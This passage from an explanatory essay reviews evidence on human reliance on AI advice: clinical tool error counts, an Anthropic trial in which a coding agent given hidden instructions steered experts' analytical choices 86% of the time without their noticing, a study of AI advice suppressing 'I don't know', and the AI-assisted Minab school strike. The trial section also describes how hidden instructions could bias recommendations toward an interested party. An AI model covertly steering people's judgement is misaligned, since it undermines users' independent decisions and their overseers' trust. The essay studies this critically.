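The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of these (58%). In another 538 visits, the clinician's own first notes contained a risk to the patient, and the advice helped to remove or reduce that risk in 118 of them (22%). Clinicians were therefore more than twice as likely to adopt potentially harmful advice as to correct their own mistakes with the tool's help. But their own mistakes were so much more common that the tool still removed or reduced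 more risks (about 80 per 1,000 visits) than it introduced (about 46). If 30% of the advice had been harmful and clinicians had still adopted 58% of it, the tool would have introduced about 175 risks per 1,000 visits, more than it removed or reduced.

This review had no comparison group, and clinicians might have corrected some of their mistakes without the tool. The count of 67 is probably also too high. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found the model had mostly failed to flag a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, and those would be inherited errors. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

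Like the earlier break-even figures, this calculation assumes that people check a reliable tool as carefully as an unreliable one. An average error rate can also hide a bad period. If a software update moved a clinic from the bottom row of the table to the top one, the heart-sound trial suggests that few doctors would notice, and one month of the resulting advice would cancel the benefit of nearly two good months. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for catching malfunctions, since they can look for unusual patterns across many patients while a doctor sees one case at a time.

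## Analysts working with an AI agent on judgement calls

The experiments with doctors used cases with a right answer, so researchers could score the advice. Much expert work also involves choosing between several reasonable options. Over-reliance in the earlier sense does not apply to these choices because none of the options is wrong. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that the agent does the work and the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, tested this assumption in a randomised trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026).

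Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what, each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing invented data about a farming cooperative. Some member farms had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending. But the board had not defined productivity, as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains, and each analyst had to make four choices before reaching an estimate.

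| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

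The first choice matters because it can determine whether a farm meets the board's threshold. In an invented example, a farm's yield rises from 5.0 to 5.3 tonnes per hectare after it joins, while its costs rise by 4%. Its yield per hectare rises by 6%, which is well above the threshold, but its yield per unit of cost rises by only 1.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 = 1.019), which is below it. Measuring yield per hectare makes sense if the farm is short of land, and measuring yield per unit of cost makes sense if it is short of money.

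For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent its side in hidden instructions. They also told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

### How far the analysts followed the agent

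On the four analytical choices, participants took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval is 81% to 91% if all 200 or so choices were independent, and 76% to 96% if each person's four choices counted as one.

The researchers registered four estimates of the agent's influence:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean, in percentage points | p-value |
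|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The 72 points in the first row are the same result as the 86%. On average, 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points.

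The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, its p-value implies an interval from just below zero to about 35 points, so the data are consistent with either no direct influence or a large one. By that stage, analysts already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for persuasion. But the agent had influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and his co-authors predicted from the leans alone whether people recommended extending or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is imprecise because it is based on at most 50 recommendations.

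When the agent disagreed with a position that participants had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases. The 53-point difference in the table implies that they switched in only about 7% of cases when the agent agreed. These percentages probably come from a few dozen choices at most, because the agent usually stated its position first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that it did so in 77% of the choices, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the agent's influence therefore came from giving an opinion when the analyst had none.

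Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but nobody suspected that the agent's opinions were random.

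These answers don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone convinced by an argument will naturally give it as their reason without saying where it came from. Many of the arguments are also presumably standard ones that some analysts would have used anyway. One way to check would be to count how often people gave the same arguments when the agent had argued for the other side. Still, a manager who read these explanations would seldom have learned that an agent was involved in the decision, much as the pilots' accounts of the false engine fire didn't show how little they had checked.

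The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a problem because researchers who have seen some results can choose a favourable analysis, even unintentionally. An effect of 72 points would show up under almost any reasonable analysis, but a borderline result such as the 17 points deserves more caution.

### Influence where neither option is wrong

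The trial compares an agent that leans one way with an agent that leans the other way, not with having no agent. Because coin flips decided which way the agent leaned, the trial can show that the agent's opinion changed what people chose. It can't show that the agent added errors, since both options were defensible.

They do set a minimum for how many choices differed from what the analysts would have chosen alone. Write u for the share who would have chosen yield per hectare without an agent. An agent that favours this measure moves the share from u to about 86%, and an agent that favours the other measure moves it from u to about 14%. If u is between those figures, the average of the two shifts is

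½[(0.86 − u) + (u − 0.14)] = 0.36.

So whatever the analysts' own preferences were, the agent changed at least 36 choices in 100 on average.

This is not necessarily bad. An analyst who sees little difference between two reasonable options loses nothing by accepting a suggestion, and her unaided choice might have reflected only the method she learned first. A persuasive colleague might have influenced analysts as much as the agent did, but the trial did not include one for comparison.

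However, some of the choices involve values as well as statistics. Weighting farms by production makes gains on large farms count for more, and a cooperative's members might object to an agent deciding that for them. A board that hires an analyst also expects her judgement to be her own. KIberblick points out that a reviewer looking for mistakes would not find this kind of influence, since the analysis contains no mistake. Anyone able to give the agent hidden instructions could then push recommendations in their favour by having it settle these choices according to an interested party's preferences instead of a coin flip.

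The 86% may be higher than ordinary use would produce. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent without such instructions might present both sides more often. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have resisted more. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence within the trial. With 50 participants, however, the trial could have detected only a large difference.

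### Analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 people did the analysis without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

The percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses without the agent and 3 of 50 with it. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (about 23% to 83% without the agent and 1% to 17% with it), but the intervals don't overlap. If the agent caused the whole difference, it prevented serious flaws in about half of all analyses, a far larger benefit than any of the medical tools produced.

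The comparison does not appear to have been randomised. The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, and 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. They may have differed from the others in skill or in how much effort they put into an online study. A fair test of the agent's net effect would assign analysts at random to work with or without it.

A smaller study shows why the result might not hold everywhere. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the help of one AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. Since all 20 had an agent, the study can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes alone.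 People who delegated heavily may also have known the least to begin with.

### When many analysts share one agent

An organisation can get a more reliable answer by asking several analysts and comparing their results. This works best if the analysts think independently. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues note that social scientists who test the same hypothesis on the same data often choose different methods and reach different conclusions. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a single estimate. The disagreement is also a sign that the answer depends on the method.

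*Correlated error* occurs when many people make the same mistake because they use the same tool. It is a danger here because ordinary agents also choose consistently. When the researchers ran the agent without hidden instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it must have made each individual choice the same way at least that often.

Suppose 100 analysts at different organisations study similar programmes. Each chooses between two methods that look equally good, but method A makes the estimate 2 points too high and method B makes it 2 points too low. If they work independently, about 50 will choose each method, and the errors will average out to about zero.

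Now give all 100 the same agent, which favours method A in 91 sessions and method B in the other nine. If people follow it 86% of the time, about 78 of the 91 choose A, and so does about one of the nine. That makes roughly 80 analysts using A and 20 using B, and their average error is

(80 × 2 − 20 × 2) ÷ 100 = 1.2 points too high.

Adding more analysts hardly helps. The table shows the typical size of the error in the average (the root mean square, in percentage points).

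| Number of analysts | Independent analysts | Analysts sharing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row, every analyst is off by 2 points with or without the agent, so a trial that scored analysts one at a time would find no added error. The harm appears only when someone combines their results or reads 80 matching reports as 80 independent confirmations. Wright quotes the Anthropic paper's warning that "apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors".

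The example assumes that unaided analysts split evenly, but people trained on the same textbooks also share habits. If 70 of the 100 would have chosen method A anyway, the average would already have been 0.8 points too high, and the agent would have added only the remaining 0.4. An agent that consistently favoured the better method would reduce the error for everyone. The quality of an agent's method choices therefore matters more when many analysts use the same agent, and a field that relies on one agent has fewer conflicting results to reveal a bad choice.

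The researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not help much on its own, because people who had already taken a side often abandoned it, as many doctors did in the heart-sound experiment. Alternatively, an agent that writes code quickly could run every possible analysis, which means 16 analyses for four choices with two options each. The board could then see how many of the 16 estimates exceed its threshold. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), a commentary on the trial, the data scientist Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives before signing an analysis.

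### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Sometimes an expert's best answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer, and some could also ask a language model.

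The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Another experiment, with 843 people, tested whether money would make them more careful. Half of them earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the table, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the shares of right answers and declined questions.

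| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake, no AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No money at stake, AI available | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| Money at stake, no AI | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Money at stake, AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often and ignored it more often, but they still lost far more than people without the AI. The average loss over six questions works out to about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it.

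Without money at stake, wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points when AI was available. People working alone answered 28% of the questions correctly, so at most 28 of those points could come from right answers that the AI turned into wrong ones. At least 19 points must have come from questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer. Counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer would hide the shift from declining to answering wrongly, which can matter a great deal in practice. A doctor who admits that she is unsure may order a test or refer the patient, but if she settles on a wrong diagnosis, she may start the wrong treatment.

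The effect also occurred in the last experiment when the advice appeared without people asking for it. They declined 1% of questions without money at stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% for people who had no AI. In an experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right might reasonably trust it on one more question. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, though all failed on the hardest. The stakes were also tiny, and the researchers did not record whether people checked the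 answers elsewhere.

The experiments therefore show how people respond to an answer they can't easily check. They don't show whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that was usually right. If they did, that could be an improvement, because under the ten-cent rule answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A person with an 80% accurate assistant and no knowledge of her own would earn an average of six cents per question by copying its answers and nothing by declining.

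## AI-assisted military targeting and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike on a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had used AI-assisted software to prepare that day's targets, and officials say human commanders made the decisions. Researchers could assign bail hearings at random to measure a tool's effect, but they cannot repeat that day's strikes without the software. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials, who disagree about how much the software mattered.

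### From the database to the strike

Intelligence analysts start compiling lists of possible targets long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the US military usually handles a *deliberate target*, a fixed site that planners select in advance. In outline:

1. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence, and enter the site's location and purpose in a database.
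2. The regional headquarters, which for Iran is US Central Command, keeps a target list built on such records. Military lawyers examine the list, and any site that someone has identified as a school comes off it.
3. Planners choose targets from the list for a particular operation and decide which weapons to use.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.
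5. A commander approves the strike.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, speeds up planning in particular. It combines data from more than 150 sources, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). Staff can plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days by clicking and dragging in a single program. Maven can suggest targets and rank ways of attacking them by fuel and munitions, while language models such as Claude summarise relevant documents. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a long-term "program of record" in March 2026, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

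Albergotti adds that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets and does less for fixed sites already on a list. Such a site enters Maven with its existing database description. If that description is ten years out of date, the recommendation will be too, unless a person or software checks the description against newer evidence.

### Minab before and after the strike

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. NPR found from old satellite images that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, Michigan Public reported. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's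 *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database planners used, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Калинин takes this from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cited Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the military's internal inquiry.

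The American and Israeli strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The Post put the strike on the school at about 10:45, during classes. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) had counted three missiles and estimated that 170 to 264 pupils were present.

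Reported deaths range from 156 to at least 175. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which includes 120 children. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, gives at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The Post reported the highest figure on 11 March. Early counts were generally higher than later ones.

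Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, CNN's Cohen reported. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the standard third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified that the event "correlated" with a US attack, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released them, O'Connor writes.

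In its published report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, although Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

### Blame in March and in September

In March, the New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A week later, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would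 have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

Bloomberg's account in September gave software a larger role. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had listed the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Калинин adds that some of them expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

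Bloomberg's sources also pointed to staff cuts. In 2022, the Pentagon launched a strategy that called for real-time mapping of civilians and deeper analysis of risks before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian casualties shrank from 40 people to nine that year, The Intercept (2026) reported. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg reported that nobody from the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

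The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both start with a wrong database entry. The officials in March mostly explained where the false information came from, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is compatible with either account.

All of this evidence is weaker than a published inquiry would be. Some of the people who talked to Bloomberg may have had reason to blame the software, just as Palantir has reason to blame the data. People who said afterwards that they had expected Maven to catch old data may also not have relied on it at the time. Their memories could be sincere but wrong, like those of the pilots in the engine-fire experiment who remembered evidence that had never been there.

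### How one strike can have several causes

In the counterfactual sense, something is a cause of the strike if the strike would not have happened without it. Several things can meet this condition at once, so asking whether humans or AI caused the strike overlooks the possibility that both could have.

In a hypothetical example, a database lists a school as a military site. Reviewers catch 60% of such mistakes, and a civilian-harm team catches 70% of the rest, so the chance of a strike is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Then the military abolishes the team, and the reviewers check less carefully because they expect their software to flag old data. If they now catch only 20% of mistakes, the chance of a strike rises to 80%.

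If the strike happens, we can ask how likely it is that restoring one safeguard would have prevented it. Write p₁ for the chance of a strike as things were and p₀ for the chance with the safeguard restored. As long as a safeguard never brings about a strike that would not otherwise have occurred, the answer is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

| What changes | Chance of a strike | Probability that the change would have prevented this strike |
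|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0% |
| The reviewers are as careful as before | 40% | 50% |
| The civilian-harm team returns | 24% | 70% |
| The database entry is correct | 0% | 100% |

The last column adds up to 220% because fixing any one of several faults may be enough to prevent the same strike. Evidence that the old data was essential therefore doesn't show that over-reliance or staff cuts were unimportant.

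The real probabilities are unknown. Current and former staff of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team could have prevented the casualties in Iran.

### The same day without Maven

There is fairly good evidence that the school would have been on a target list without Maven. The wrong entry was years old, and Albergotti thinks the compound was likely on a list the US had compiled over decades. To that extent, the strike resulted from an existing error. But the master list presumably contained far more sites than anyone could attack in a day. If Maven moved the school onto the first day's list, it may have affected whether and when the strike happened, even though it did not create the false description. The Arms Control Association describes a preliminary assessment that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate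 human supervision, which would be consistent with Maven having played that role.

It is much less clear that a slower process would have caught the mistake. The evidence was easy to find, and one analyst found it in 2019, but the military's ordinary procedures had left the entry uncorrected for about a decade, most of it in peacetime. Slow procedures have failed in the same way before. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because intelligence databases still had the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

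The loss of the civilian-harm team counts against Maven only if the Pentagon cut the team because of Maven, as the clinic ended its second review to pay for its program. The Pentagon seems willing to replace some of the team's work with software, since The Intercept reports that it is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. But Allam attributes the cuts to a new emphasis on "lethality", and no public evidence shows that Maven led to them. If the administration would have cut the team without Maven, the loss of that check was a separate cause of the strike.

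The remaining difference is the pace of the war. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Bloomberg's sources said that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

### What speed does to the number of mistakes

A throughput effect can occur even if the software makes no individual decision worse. Suppose 1% of the sites on a target list are really civilian and reviewers catch 60% of these, so 0.4% of approved strikes are mistakes. The staff can prepare 250 targets a day by hand and 1,000 with software.

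| | Strikes in a day | Share that are mistakes | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 250 | 0.4% | 1 |
| With software, same care | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |
| With software that helps reviewers catch 80% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| With software and hurried reviewers who catch 40% | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 |

Write n for the number of strikes and e for the error rate, with 0 for work by hand and 1 for work with the software. The change in mistaken strikes is

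n₁e₁ − n₀e₀ = (n₁ − n₀)e₀ + n₁(e₁ − e₀).

The first term on the right is the throughput effect, which adds three mistaken strikes in each row with software. The second term is the effect of a changed error rate. In the third row it subtracts only two, so civilians are still worse off than under the slow process, even though the error rate is half as high. The error rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the number of mistakes at one.

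The last row may be the most realistic if the number of reviewers stays the same. Ten people working ten hours each have a total of 6,000 minutes, which is 24 minutes per target for 250 targets and six minutes per target for 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

This assumes that the slower force would never have carried out the other 750 strikes. If it had carried them out over the next three days, it would have made the same four mistakes by the end of the fourth day, and the software would only have made three of them happen sooner. Something similar may apply to Iran. O'Connor cites a report that by July Cooper had described the list of designated targets as "mostly exhausted", so a slower campaign might well have reached the Minab compound eventually.

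A later strike on the same coordinates might have killed fewer people. The missiles hit the school about an hour after the war began, while children were in class. A day or two later, parents might have kept their children at home, and the building might have been empty.

The public record doesn't show that the military needed Maven to hit 1,000 targets that day. Planners can spend weeks preparing for the first day of a war, and the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits the pace. An IRGC naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might have been an early target even in a much smaller campaign. Maven probably made the pace easier to achieve, and faster work leaves less time to check each site, but it is unknown whether Maven or the pace determined what happened in Minab.

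One argument for speed is that hitting more targets early could in principle shorten a war and so reduce its total harm. In this war, however, Iran was still attacking US forces almost nine months later, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Investigators had examined soldiers' trust in automated weapons long before Minab. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and flags threats for the crew. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

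The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that category were very broad, and the jet's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had held fire.

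In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to every hostile missile. Over that many flights, a system that misclassified one in 20,000 as a missile would make the error about twice.

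These shootings are clearer examples of introduced errors than Minab, because the machine itself produced the false information. Without the computer's classification, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have seen no missile to fire at. Patriot also protected troops from real missiles, so these errors alone don't establish its net effect. In Minab, people supplied the false information, and it is unclear whether Maven made others less likely to notice it.

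The British inquiry had enough evidence to establish what the crew saw, how long they had to act and what their training covered. The same kind of evidence from Central Command would settle much of the dispute about Minab.

### Somalia after Maven

One strike can't show whether Maven raises or lowers civilian harm in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept published together on 18 November 2026, looked at many strikes. It found that US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm.

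President Trump had already loosened the rules for strikes in March 2017, when he declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This exempted strikes there from a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would die. Commanders could also approve more attacks without going through the White House. US Africa Command reported carrying out 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The 2017 figure was at least double the 2016 figure, although Maven arrived only in December 2017. Looser rules could therefore explain much of the rise in both strikes and deaths, and the totals don't show how much Maven contributed.

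Total civilian deaths can also rise while each strike kills fewer civilians on average. Suppose 20 strikes a year kill 10 civilians, and after a new tool arrives, 60 strikes a year kill 18. Deaths have risen by 80%, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. If the tool found the targets for the 40 extra strikes, it added to the deaths even though it made each strike less deadly, but it may have saved lives if a change of policy produced those strikes.

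Separating these possibilities would require a record of every strike that includes the rules in force, the type of target, whether Maven contributed and an independent count of casualties. The share of strikes that used Maven is still classified. Even with such a record, comparing strikes with and without Maven could be misleading, because commanders may have used it for the most difficult operations, much as German radiologists chose which mammograms to read in the AI viewer. It would be better to compare each base, from the date it received Maven, with bases under the same rules that were still waiting for it. Yemen might serve as a comparison for Somalia, because the White House had relaxed the rules in both countries, but only if the forces involved in Yemen did not also have Maven.

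Shabibi's finding weakens advocates' claim that AI targeting spares civilians by making strikes more precise. If that effect were large, it might have been visible in Somalia. It is up to advocates to produce the records that would show it.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also describes a Syrian case from the same investigation, in which Maven's contribution is easier to trace. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of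 a second review.

If Barakat was telling the truth, this was probably an introduced error, because the commander might not have known the vehicle was there without Maven's detection. However, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat.

### Software that looks for mistakes

The same technology could prevent strikes like the one in Minab. The 2019 note was in an American system, so linking two databases might have been enough to stop this one. The Decoder describes another proposal, to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any inconsistencies to a person. This could have caught the school, which had its own website. Computers can make these tedious comparisons for every site on a list every day, which a hurried reviewer cannot.

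The earlier example of a list of 1,000 sites, ten of them actually civilian, shows why this is attractive. Suppose an automatic check flags nine of the ten and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 990. Reviewers then have about 59 sites to examine closely, of which roughly one in seven is a real error. At an hour per site, ten reviewers would finish in about six hours.

Reviewers might stop looking at the unflagged sites, an omission error like those the students made with the cockpit aid. In this example, relying on the check would still be an improvement, since it misses one civilian site and manual review missed four. But if the check caught only half of the civilian sites, it would miss five, and relying on it would be worse than manual review. Staff who believed that Maven was already making such comparisons, as Bloomberg's sources described, would have been relying on a check that caught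 nothing.

Image recognition may not be reliable enough for every version of this idea. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures are old and concern objects in images. Matching a database entry against a map is a different and probably easier task.

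The military has begun to make changes along these lines. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. But it cannot correct the official databases, so a person has to act on each flag and make sure the wrong entry does not return. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. The changes suggest that such features were feasible and that they were missing on 28 February partly because of choices about what to build.

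### Testing targeting software without real strikes

There is no public randomised comparison of strikes with and without Maven, and there are good reasons not to run one. Commanders would be reluctant to withhold a tool that they think protects their troops, and the civilians at risk could not consent. The results would also be hard to assess. If reviewers wrongly removed a legitimate target, nobody might ever investigate the site, so there would be little evidence of the error. Mistaken strikes can also go unrecorded, especially now that the Pentagon has scrapped its database of civilian-harm records, as The Intercept reported.

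A simulation could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give trained targeting staff archived files, some of which describe a school or clinic as a military site, and ask which targets they would approve. They would randomly assign each person to work with either Maven or older tools, and to have either the usual time or a quarter of it. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the software's recommendations from the effect of speed. If errors rose only when time was short, for example, the remedy would be more reviewers or fewer targets, and replacing Maven would not help.

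The staged errors would have to be rare, because staff who come across a mislabelled school in every tenth file will soon start checking for them. Each person would therefore have to review many files, which would make the experiment expensive, though its cost would be small compared with that of a war.

An audit could measure the baseline error rate. Independent analysts with the right clearances could take a random sample of the target list as it stood on 27 February, including sites that nobody struck, and compare each site with recent images and public information. The sample would need to be large. When a sample contains no errors, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. If analysts found no errors in 300 sites, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 135 of 13,500 strikes. If they found none in 3,000 sites,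 the limit would fall to 0.1%, or about 14 strikes.

Auditors could also use the software's logs to find out when Maven first recommended the Minab site, whether anyone opened its images and how long they looked. The logs would show if nobody had opened an image, but they can't prove that a reviewer understood it, as the space-capsule experiment showed. Finally, auditors could run the list through the revised version of Maven to see whether it flags the school. Because its developers revised it with Minab in mind, a fairer test would use other sites that the military is known to have misidentified, mixed with genuine targets to check for false alarms.

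## Laws that require human oversight, and the evidence behind them

The European Union's AI Act exempts military software such as Maven but requires human oversight of many civilian tools. In the United States, a doctor's review can replace a regulator's for medical software. Both approaches rely on people to catch the software's mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

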